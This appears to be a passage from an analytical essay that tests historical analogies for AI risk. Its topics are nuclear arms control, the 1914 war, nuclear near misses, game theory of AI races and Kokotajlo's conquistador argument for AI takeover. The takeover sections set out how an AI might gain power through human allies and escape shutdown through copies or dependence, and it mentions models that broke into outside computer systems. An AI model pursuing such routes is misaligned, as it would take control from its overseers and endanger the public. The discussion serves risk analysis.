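Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure to many causes, which Hatz lists as the growing hostility of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe say in their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, though the support may be "tenuous and cynical". They describe the policymaking as muddling through, with little sign of a grand strategy. The lesson they draw for AI is that a crisis can briefly make ambitious proposals respectable, but cooperation still faces many obstacles.

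Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, give a simpler explanation. They conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw the proposal as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that no country should expect a rival to accept an AI agreement that locks in one side's lead. They argue that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty once each could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty came into force in 1970, twenty-four years after Baruch's speech.

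Boudreaux's explanation is attractive because it traces the failure to the terms of the deal, which can be corrected. But the evidence for it is incomplete, because Moscow never had a formal offer on fairer terms and nobody knows whether it would have accepted one. The Soviet Union had expanded its bomb programme immediately after Hiroshima, and Stalin may have wanted his own bomb whatever Washington proposed. If so, the plan's unfairness was more his justification for refusing than his reason. The warning against one-sided agreements is sensible, but the Baruch Plan does not show that a fair agreement would have succeeded.

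The comparison became topical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Over the summer, AI companies had reported that their models had broken into outside computer systems. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* claims that China has read these calls much as Moscow read the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to consolidate an American advantage. The article cites no Chinese source, so this claim is better treated as a plausible guess than as a report.

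Beijing might think so because a slowdown by everyone would preserve the current order, which benefits the leader most. But the comparison is weaker than the article implies. Baruch spoke for a government, and had a detailed plan and a monopoly to bargain with. Amodei and Altman run companies, and President Trump does not support a slowdown, so China has no American offer to reject. A voluntary pause by American companies alone would also narrow their lead, whereas Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the end. The suspicion would be justified only if an agreement also bound China, and the fairness of that agreement would depend on details that nobody has yet proposed.

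The public mood also differs. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on an analysis in the magazine Foreign Affairs, argues that the recent incidents are too remote from ordinary life to create lasting political pressure, and that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. However, historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of those involved thought they could not prevent that spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up.

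According to Digi24, Amodei recommends Rhodes's history of the bomb to his employees and has compared himself with Szilard. The comparison could mean several things, because Szilard kept the chain reaction secret, alerted President Roosevelt to it, helped build the first reactor and then tried to stop the government from using the bomb. It is fair as a claim to have foreseen a danger while working on the technology, but the two men's positions are almost opposite. When Szilard asked the French to keep their research secret in 1939, he had neither a job nor a home, and they ignored him partly because he was obscure, whereas Amodei easily gets a hearing. Both men have been suspected of self-interest. British physicists wrongly thought that Szilard wanted money from his patent. Amodei will find the charge harder to answer because, unlike Szilard, he has a company to protect.

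## War by accident in 1914 and the Cold War

Many people believe that Europe stumbled into the First World War in 1914, and that the United States and the Soviet Union nearly stumbled into a nuclear war several times after 1945. In both stories, leaders prepare for a war they hope to avoid and then cannot stop it. Scientists could leave the Manhattan Project, as Rotblat did, but in an accidental war, it is too late to back out by the time anyone wants to. People who apply these stories to AI worry that companies, armies or governments could end up in the same position.

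### From preparation to war

The claimed mechanism begins with distrust between two rivals. Neither can tell whether the other's weapons are for attack or defence, so each prepares for the worst and takes the other's preparations as further evidence of hostility. If moving first would give a large advantage, both make plans that save time, and perhaps build machines that detect and respond to an attack. These plans are hard to change at short notice, so in a crisis leaders must act before they know whether an alarm is genuine or an offer is sincere. One side's precaution then triggers the other's plan, and the conflict escalates too quickly for anyone to stop it.

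The mechanism depends heavily on the advantage of moving first. Van Evera (1984) argued in *Cult of the Offensive* that before 1914 Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short, which made waiting look dangerous. During the Cold War, strategists tried to remove the advantage of moving first through deterrence. If each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first, and a leader who sees an alarm can wait before responding. Missiles that might not survive a first strike undermine this, because their owner has to use them quickly or risk losing them. Some now want to extend the logic of deterrence to AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

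Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, apply the mechanism to armies. They expect AI to speed up fighting until people can no longer follow it, so that commanders who want to keep up must let machines decide. If several countries also let their systems retaliate automatically, a false alarm could start a war before anyone intervened. They call this a flash war, after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another cut the value of shares by a trillion dollars in minutes. The market soon recovered, as they point out, but a country might not recover from a war. Their evidence that governments would automate retaliation is weaker. They cite MonsterMind, an American system for detecting and blocking cyberattacks that a leak revealed in 2014, but automatic retaliation was only suggested as a future capability.

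The comparison is looser for companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of AI companies and one between the United States and China. In both, each competitor treats the others' progress as a reason to hurry. But a company that hesitates loses ground over weeks or months, so its managers have time to read a safety report and change their minds. Their situation is closer to the long arms race before 1914 than to the last week of July 1914.

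### Did anyone lose control in 1914?

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia, Germany promised to back it, and Russia stood by Serbia. Germany expected to have to fight both Russia and its ally France. Under the Schlieffen Plan, Germany would defeat France first, by way of Belgium, while the slower Russian army was still assembling. The plan would fail if Russia got far ahead with mobilisation, which meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by train. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and within a week most of the great powers were at war. TIME's *What Historians Get Wrong About World War I* (2014) puts the dead at about 10 million soldiers and 7 million civilians. It denies that the world went to war by accident.

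The best-known name for the view that war broke out by accident in 1914 comes from A. J. P. Taylor's 1969 book *War by Timetable*. Barbara Tuchman had told a similar story in *The Guns of August* (1962), in which heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". This view best fits the events of 1 August, when the Kaiser wanted to send his army east against Russia and leave France alone. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that redirecting the trains was impossible.

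Taylor's view varied. In 1945 he blamed German elites who saw war as a way out of their troubles at home. RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011) cites his 1954 history of European diplomacy as the classic account of how the war began automatically. But William Mulligan's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, on 1914-1918-online, reports that the same book blamed incompetent German politicians and aggressive generals.

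In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had planned the war because they feared that their position was worsening at home and abroad. He traced the plan to a "war council" that the Kaiser held with his military chiefs in December 1912. Fischer's view had become orthodox by the 1970s. Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014) quotes the diary of an admiral who attended the meeting. According to the diary, Moltke wanted war "the sooner the better" but, to the admiral's dismay, did not propose an ultimatum that would start one. The entry is good evidence that Moltke wanted war, but not that the meeting decided anything, and historians still disagree about the meeting.

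Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread responsibility more widely. The book is, in Clark's phrase, "saturated with agency", although its title suggests people who did not know what they were doing. It describes how decisions in Paris, London and St Petersburg, as well as in Berlin and Vienna, combined to produce results that the people making them often had not intended.

In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), written with Jervis and other colleagues, the UCLA historian Marc Trachtenberg questions both Fischer's account and the timetable explanation. Fischer had portrayed the German generals as impatient to begin. Trachtenberg finds that they were largely reacting to what they were learning about preparations Russia had begun in secret after meetings on 24 and 25 July. The secrecy is good evidence that Russian leaders knew the preparations were dangerous, because they could have taken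 harmless measures openly.

Russia took the risk to show that it was not bluffing. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, backed Austria firmly as long as he thought that it was. On 29 July he learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution. The military measures that cut diplomacy short in Tuchman's account had therefore also prompted Germany to seek a settlement. Trachtenberg concludes that a threat convinces an opponent only if it carries a real risk of war. He thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently if Russia had mobilised more slowly and Britain had acted sooner in its diplomacy.

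Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker reply in the same debate that Trachtenberg makes the powers look too alike. Copeland thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a local success against Serbia, because Russia would soon be too strong to fight. He thinks France and Russia mobilised only because they expected war within days. Trachtenberg's most striking evidence that France thought similarly is a note from 6 August in which President Raymond Poincaré worried that Germany might accept American mediation, because peace would leave it as strong as ever. But the war had begun by then, so the note is weak evidence of what Poincaré wanted in July.

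Some leaders did not fully understand the mobilisation plans. Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor who wrote one of the most detailed histories of the crisis, criticised the Russian foreign minister for misunderstanding mobilisation. But Albertini gave the final responsibility to Germany's military planners, whose mobilisation plan ensured war. The part of the timetable story that holds up best is that Germany's preparations included an invasion, and some foreign leaders may not have realised this.

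On the whole, though, the war was started by people's decisions rather than by railway timetables. Holger Herwig, who co-edited a comparative study of the war's origins, reports that in each country the study examined, a group of five to perhaps ten people decided to go to war. They could accept the risk of a catastrophe without wanting one. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, describes Bethmann's policy as a "calculated risk". Bethmann backed a local war in the Balkans and accepted the danger of a continental one because he hoped to split Germany's opponents. The timetables mattered because they left him so little time to back down once Russia had refused to stand aside.

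If the war was a gamble, it offers a different warning about AI. Tuchman's version suggests slower procedures, better communication and people with the authority to halt a machine. Those measures would have done less to restrain leaders who understood the danger and accepted it, either because they expected the other side to give way or because they thought their own position would only get worse.

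Ferguson's fear about China is of the second kind. He suggests that Xi Jinping might try to seize Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most sophisticated chips, before America's lead in AI becomes decisive. He compares the present with the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only America had the bomb. But the Soviet Union spent those years building its own bomb rather than attacking, which undermines his point. Ferguson also has no direct evidence of Xi's intentions. The history of 1914 supports only the general claim that fear of falling behind can lead a government to take enormous risks. Unlike a hotline, the arms control agreement Ferguson recommends would at least address that fear.

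### Arkhipov, the training tape and Petrov

The most famous near miss took place on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, on the Soviet submarine B-59. In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the submarine to surface. The crew, half-suffocated and out of radio contact, did not know whether a war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. On any other submarine there, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it.

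Parts of this are well documented. American deck logs record the practice depth charges and show that the submarine surfaced that evening. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. An earlier posting by the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, describes extreme temperatures and equipment failures on the Soviet submarines.

What happened during the confrontation is less certain. The National Security Archive (2022) published an account that Arkhipov gave in 1997, when he was the only living eyewitness to events on the conning tower, the raised platform from which officers command a surfaced submarine. He said that searchlights, low-flying aircraft and gunfire had blinded and shocked Savitsky, the captain, who might have dived and used his weapons. Arkhipov did not mention a nuclear order or say that he had helped prevent one. The commander of another submarine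 later said that Savitsky had called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get down the stairway quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were in the way. By his account, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

According to Peace News, a British pacifist paper, three officers from B-59 gave a different account. They agreed that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced. None of the three saw the exchange on the tower. An exhausted captain therefore probably called for the weapon, and Arkhipov plausibly calmed him down, but the story of a two-to-one vote to fire is much less certain. No one knows how President Kennedy would have responded to a nuclear torpedo. Space Daily's *The Soviet naval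 officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) nevertheless calls Arkhipov "the reason most people alive today exist".

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. The US air force sent up fighters and alerted bomber crews. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and ended the alarm within minutes. Popular accounts add that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a telephone call that night reporting 2,200 incoming missiles. That story comes from a memoir by his former aide Robert Gates and may be about another false alarm, in June 1980.

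On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the early warning system reported several American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues say that protocol required the Soviet Union to respond to such a report with nuclear weapons, and that a counterstrike would probably have followed if Petrov had passed the warning on. This is a guess about what other people would have done, since Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors could also have doubted the warning. Radar would have found no missiles, though perhaps too late to prevent a counterstrike.

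Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the stories of Arkhipov and Petrov that "luck rather than wisdom" has saved humanity from nuclear war, and that people should not rely on luck again with AI. This is a little unfair to both men, who showed good judgement, but it was luck that they were on duty, and a safety system should not depend on who happens to be there. The 1979 alarm is a counterexample, because independent sensors and a routine check caught the error without any exceptional person. Both kinds of case support the recommendation against fully automatic retaliation, because if a machine had acted on the first warning in 1979 or 1983, neither the sensor check nor Petrov's judgement would have helped.

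### What 77 years of peace can prove

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so at least two countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If each year independently has the same chance *p* of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years is (1 − *p*)<sup>77</sup>. That is about 93% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, about 46% if it is 1%, and about 2% if it is 5%.

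The peace is therefore strong evidence against a constant annual risk as high as 5%, since 77 years without nuclear war would be about 24 times more likely at 1%. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between 1% and 0.1%, because the same peace is only twice as likely at the lower figure. Yet the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 77 years is 54% at 1% a year and about 7% at 0.1%. The record is consistent both with the view that deterrence has worked and with the view that the world has been lucky.

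The risk of nuclear war has not been constant. Kennedy reportedly put the odds during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. Suppose the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in each of the other 76 years. The chance of avoiding nuclear war in all 77 years would be 0.67 × 0.93, or about 62%. With these invented figures, most of the risk falls in 1962, and decades of calm are very weak evidence about what would happen in the next crisis.

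Arithmetic also limits what the near misses can show. If three incidents had each carried an even chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all three would have been one in eight. With ten such incidents, it would have been about one in a thousand. The longer the list of incidents said to have had even odds, the more strongly the absence of war suggests that most were much safer. Survivorship complicates this inference, because anyone who survived to study the incidents would find that war had been avoided, however dangerous they had been.

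A long peace can also end. In the Cambridge Blog article, the political scientist Jack Levy calls the First World War improbable in one sense, because wars between the leading powers had been growing less frequent. Someone who applied the same formula in July 1914 to the 99 years since Waterloo would have concluded that a general European war was unlikely in any given year. That conclusion may have been right, but war had begun by August. People who argue about AI have even less evidence, because they have only a few years' experience of highly capable systems, and the systems keep changing.

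### Two games and one changed number

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a September 2026 commentary, the columnist Andreas Kluth compares AI competition with games that strategists applied to nuclear war. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. Kluth also describes a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, and one who gives up on it gets only a rabbit.

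He gives no payoffs, but invented ones make the differences clear. Suppose two AI developers can each race or slow down. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races, the rival slows | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It slows, the rival races | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | −20 | 2 |

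In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer gets a higher payoff by racing, whether its rival goes slowly (4 rather than 3) or also races (2 rather than 1). Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they could get by going slowly. Good intentions don't help, because a developer that slows down alone gets the worst payoff, 1. The developers need an agreement they can check and enforce. If they expect to meet again many times, fear of retaliation in later rounds can be enough to enforce the agreement, and Kluth attributes the stability of Cold War deterrence to this kind of repeated play. That would not work in AI if the first developer to succeed gained a lasting advantage, since there might be no later round.

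Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in the result when both sides race. In Chicken, the best reply to a racing rival is to slow down. If *q* is the chance that the rival races, racing gives 4 − 24*q* on average and slowing gives 3 − 2*q*, so racing is better only when *q* is below 1/22, or about 4.5%. Each side therefore wants to convince the other that it will never slow down. A public vow to keep racing might help a player win at Chicken, but it achieves nothing in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because the rival would race anyway.

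Kluth thinks that Chicken fits AI better, and illustrates it with the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, because both would die, but each can make a fire more likely and hope that the other gives in first. Trachtenberg reads the Russian preparations of July 1914 as this kind of brinkmanship. Kluth goes too far in treating Chicken itself as a loss of control, because its drivers can still steer. The danger he describes comes from Schelling's example, in which a fire can start by accident.

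In Chicken, both drivers also survive if one swerves, which may not carry over to AI. If a single developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, neither it nor a rival that slowed down would be safe, so the 4 for racing and the 1 for slowing down would both become −20. Nobody who accepted those figures would have any reason to race. Developers that race anyway must think disaster is less likely than the figures imply, or trust themselves more than their rivals. Their disagreement with critics is then about the size of the risk, which game theory cannot settle.

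Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how racing can still look rational. A country's leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war. If racing risks only extinction and holding back risks only defeat, racing has the lower expected loss when extinction is less than about ten times as bad as defeat. Few people would, on reflection, judge extinction to be so little worse, but leaders who equate their country's defeat with the end of everything might.

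In the Stag Hunt, neither side gains by racing against a rival that slows down. With the payoffs in the table, slowing down is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is more likely to slow down than to race. Both sides need reassurance, and inspections that each can see would provide much of it. Kluth hopes that America and China can move to this game by focusing on the benefits of AI they could share.

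Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate with Trachtenberg, taught the Prisoner's Dilemma in his first class each year, and a student occasionally asked, "Who put the people in this situation?" The question applies to AI because governments and companies can change the payoffs. A law that penalised unsafe releases would make racing while a rival holds back less profitable, and tighter security would make it harder for a rival to catch up by theft.

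Kluth himself questions these comparisons because AI systems might become players too. Deterrence and Chicken both depend on players fearing disaster, and an AI system might not fear it. If it gave no weight to its own destruction or anyone else's, a threat of mutual ruin would not deter it.

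## Conquest by small forces

In the early 1500s, Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men set out against the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest in the Americas, and both fell within a few years. People who worry about AI use these conquests to argue that a newcomer with a modest advantage in technology, planning or knowledge can take over a far larger society. If they are right, an AI system could be dangerous without being all-powerful.

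### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) made the best-known case for this argument. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he was answering people who reasoned that an AI would start out in a laboratory with very few resources, so it would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

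Kokotajlo's counterexamples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, has only somewhat better technology and cunning, knows little about the place, and its members are fighting each other. He infers that a takeover by a small AI in "mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think.

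He does not claim that such a takeover is likely, and he writes that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he calls them "suggestive". He also warned that he was not a historian. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then removed the limit after reading three history books. His argument is that such a takeover can happen because similar ones have happened before, so one sound case is enough to support it.

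### Cajamarca and Tenochtitlan

In November 1532 Pizarro reached Cajamarca, a town in the Peruvian Andes, with 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback. They had four small cannons and a dozen harquebuses (early, slow-loading guns). Atahualpa, the Inca ruler, had camped nearby with perhaps 80,000 troops. His commanders had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and an epidemic had struck the empire. According to the Spanish chronicles, Atahualpa planned to enslave a few of the Spaniards for their skills and kill the rest.

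On 16 November Atahualpa came into the town square at Pizarro's invitation with several thousand attendants, who carried almost no weapons. The Spaniards were hiding in the surrounding buildings. They opened fire, charged, killed two or three thousand people and took Atahualpa prisoner. Most accounts report no Spanish deaths. The armed troops outside the town fled without a fight.

The 168 Spaniards massacred a nearly defenceless crowd and captured the Inca emperor, which paralysed his army of 80,000 without their having to defeat it. They ruled through him for months and then executed him. The rest of the conquest took far more people and time. By one estimate, more than 40,000 local allies helped the Spaniards take the capital, Cuzco, in 1533, and Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

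Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers and headed for Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Mexica, usually called the Aztecs. On the way he fought the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Mexica, and then allied with them. The Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into the city that November, and by their own account they soon took him hostage. Holding the ruler hostage worked less well than it later did in Peru, because Moctezuma lost authority as he obeyed Spanish orders. After Spanish troops massacred people at a festival, the city rose against them. Cortés now had about 1,300 soldiers, having defeated and absorbed a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The Spaniards fled the city on the night of 30 June 1520. Estimates of their losses range from 800 to 1,200 men.

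Smallpox then spread through central Mexico and killed many of the Mexica leaders. The following May, Cortés returned to besiege the city with a much larger allied army and thirteen boats to control the lake.

| | Spaniards | Local allies | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000–12,000 | 20,000 warriors or more | The Mexica drive the Spaniards out |
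| Tenochtitlan, May–August 1521 | 1,000–1,400 | 50,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 warriors | The city falls |
| Cajamarca, November 1532 | 168 | A few chiefs, who stayed out of the fighting | Several thousand attendants, with up to 80,000 troops nearby | The Spaniards capture Atahualpa |

These figures are rough because, according to HistoryNet, they come from conquistadors, who exaggerated in their own favour. But the contrast between 1520 and 1521 is too large for exaggeration alone to explain. Cortés had similar numbers of Spaniards both times, with similar weapons. They barely escaped in 1520, when they had few allies, and won in 1521, when they had dozens of allies for every Spaniard. Other conditions also differed, since in 1520 the Mexica had trapped the Spaniards inside the city, and the boats and the smallpox came later. Still, the contrast is strong evidence that Spanish weapons alone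 were not enough to win.

### Steel, smallpox and allies

The historian Matthew Restall has spent much of his career correcting the heroic version of these events. In a passage from his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he attributes most of the outcome to disease, divisions among native peoples, and steel swords. He argues that the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. He gives guns much less weight because the Spaniards had few of them, the powder got damp, and a soldier was lucky to fire once before using his gun as a club. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of Restall's work, finds his argument weaker when he disputes the superiority of Spanish weapons. But even Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a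 textbook feature that rates those weapons highly, concludes that the weapons alone could not have overcome the Mexicans' numbers.

Disease is a harder problem for Kokotajlo. Matthew Barnett, who objected to the essay, argued that disease was the main reason the American empires fell. Kokotajlo replied that it could hardly have cut their strength by more than about 90%. Even after a cut that large, a force invading a region 10,000 times its size would be outmatched a thousand to one. He assumes that strength falls in proportion to population, but a state that loses its ruler and commanders may be unable to act together even if most of its soldiers survive.

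However, smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and the scale of the 1520 epidemic is disputed. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* examines a claim that no catastrophe occurred that year. The epidemic is the best documented case of a new disease striking a people with no immunity, so if the claim were right, accounts of similar catastrophes elsewhere would also be in doubt. In Peru, disease and division may not be separate causes of the conquest. Before reading further, Kokotajlo predicted in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that he would find disease had helped start the Inca civil war.

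His best answer to Barnett is the case of Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war and sometimes faced enemies with more cannons than he had. But Afonso had better ships and more support from home than the other two, and he wanted ports, so he left the surrounding empires in place. So the conquerors took over a whole society only in the two cases with an epidemic.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' other advantage was diplomatic and strategic skill, which they gained from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while the people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders. Restall's later work questions even this. According to Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra's 2019 review of Restall's book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, published under the same title, Restall thinks the Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan and planned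 a massacre on the way for which Cortés took credit. He sees the final siege as a war among the Nahua, the peoples of central Mexico, that Cortés's captains did not control. Restall also believes that Moctezuma brought the Spaniards into the city as curiosities for his collection. Moctezuma left no account of his motives, so this is a guess, and much less secure than the evidence about who did the fighting.

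Kokotajlo says his conclusion would be even stronger if the conquerors had no special skill, since they would have succeeded with a smaller advantage. This follows only if nothing else compensated for the lack of skill. If epidemics, local wars and Spanish reinforcements did, the conquerors depended heavily on circumstances, and the cases are weaker evidence of what a small advantage can do.

### How a small force grows

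In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A newcomer can defeat opponents one at a time, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. He said that 98% of Cortés's army was native.

Suppose a force of 500 doubles every time it wins and is destroyed the first time it loses. After eight wins it has 128,000 members. Its chance of winning all eight fights is about 0.4% if it has an even chance in each, 17% if it has an 80% chance, and 66% if it has a 95% chance. A modest advantage in each fight therefore makes a large difference over a whole campaign, which is the most convincing part of Kokotajlo's argument.

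The example also shows why famous conquests are a poor guide to how often such campaigns succeed. With an 80% chance of winning each fight, about five out of six expeditions fail, and few people remember the failures. In the essay, Kokotajlo denied that the conquistadors had many failures and only a few successes. By Restall's count, however, failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and the failures included early attempts on Yucatán and a journey into Amazonia. When someone asked about failures after the talk, Kokotajlo estimated that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had found little and died of starvation or something similar, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. He argues that the Americas had no other empires as large for anyone to fail against. That is fair, but it leaves only two cases, far too few to estimate a frequency.

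### What this means for AI

One form of the AI argument is that a system invents superior weapons and overpowers everybody. The conquests give this very little support, because when Cortés had to rely mainly on his own men and weapons, he lost. They don't refute it either, since an AI might develop a much larger advantage than steel gave Cortés.

In another form, a system gains power through people who have their own reasons to work with it. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who do not. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are in charge and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. Restall's corrections strengthen this version. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to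 join Cortés against an old enemy, and may well have thought they were using him. They kept some privileges afterwards, but the Spaniards ended up ruling. Companies or governments that adopt powerful AI to beat their rivals could make a similar mistake.

Kokotajlo's reply also needs qualifying. Cortés did not start out stronger than the Mexica, but by 1521 his coalition was probably about as large as the army defending Tenochtitlan. A newcomer may not need superior strength at the beginning, but may still have to gather comparable strength before it can win. Cortés took two years to do that, largely in the open. An AI that had to recruit people or organisations might also give others time to notice.

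### The gorilla problem

Russell raises a related worry in *Human Compatible* that involves no battles. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Russell calls this the gorilla problem and asks whether people could keep control of their future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. As in his argument about objectives, the machines would not have to be hostile.

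Russell's argument depends on a large gap in intelligence, whereas Kokotajlo's is interesting because the Spaniards' advantage was small. The people of Mexico and Peru were as intelligent as the Spaniards. Presenting the conquests as a smaller version of the gorilla problem implies that they were not, and repeats what SuperSummary's study guide to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes as the myth of Spanish superiority.

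The gorilla problem also leaves out how humans turned intelligence into power. A gorilla could overpower a lone human in a forest. Humans came to dominate through large numbers, cooperation, and tools and knowledge accumulated over many generations. An AI system might skip much of that process by learning from what people have already written, but the history of gorillas is not evidence of how quickly it could turn knowledge into power. People also decide which machines to build, a kind of control that gorillas never had over human evolution.

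### Where an AI system differs from a conquistador

Cortés and Pizarro went looking for wealth and power. Their conquests show what such people could do, but are not evidence that an AI system would want anything similar. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors*, a later essay that uses the comparison, acknowledges that it assumes an alignment failure, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. That assumption needs separate support, such as Russell's argument about objectives. Human motives also restrained the conquerors a little. They wanted tribute and labour, so they needed living subjects and left many local rulers in place. An AI with no use for people would lack that reason to spare them.

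The conquerors also had a homeland that their opponents could not reach. Kokotajlo writes that they more or less completed the conquests without support from home. This is true in that Spain never committed more than a small part of its strength, but Spaniards kept arriving. Another review of *When Montezuma Met Cortés* stresses Restall's point that a steady flow of them backed the mostly native army. The Mexica could destroy most of a Spanish force in one night and face a new one within a year. By contrast, an AI system runs on computers and electricity that people own and maintain, so its operators can cut off its supplies if they notice the danger in time. This protection would be much weaker if copies were running elsewhere, or if the operators depended on the system too heavily to switch it off.

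People build and train AI systems, so they can examine and change them before giving them any power. Moctezuma had no such influence over Cortés. But Cortés also knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, and at first he needed two interpreters, one translating for the other, to speak to Moctezuma. An AI system trained on a society's own writing, by contrast, can already use its languages and has information about its institutions and quarrels, and its users may have given it access to their accounts and machines.

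Pizarro's plan to seize Atahualpa at Cajamarca closely resembled what Cortés had done thirteen years earlier, when he took Moctezuma hostage in the Aztec capital. Atahualpa apparently knew nothing about it, so he lacked that warning. People today can learn from one AI system's misbehaviour before they trust the next, but only if its developers detect the misbehaviour and report it.

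## Accidents with complex technology

Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, who set out to conquer, the people involved in most technological disasters intend no harm, and many are trying to prevent it. Writers who warn about AI cite such accidents to argue that good intentions and expensive safeguards may not be enough. Since the summer of 2026, they have also been able to cite accidents with AI itself.

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

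At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but nuclear fuel gives off heat long after the chain reaction stops. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened, then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the controls signalled the valve to close, and the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, while the operators believed, because of a misleading gauge, that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted, though very little radiation escaped.

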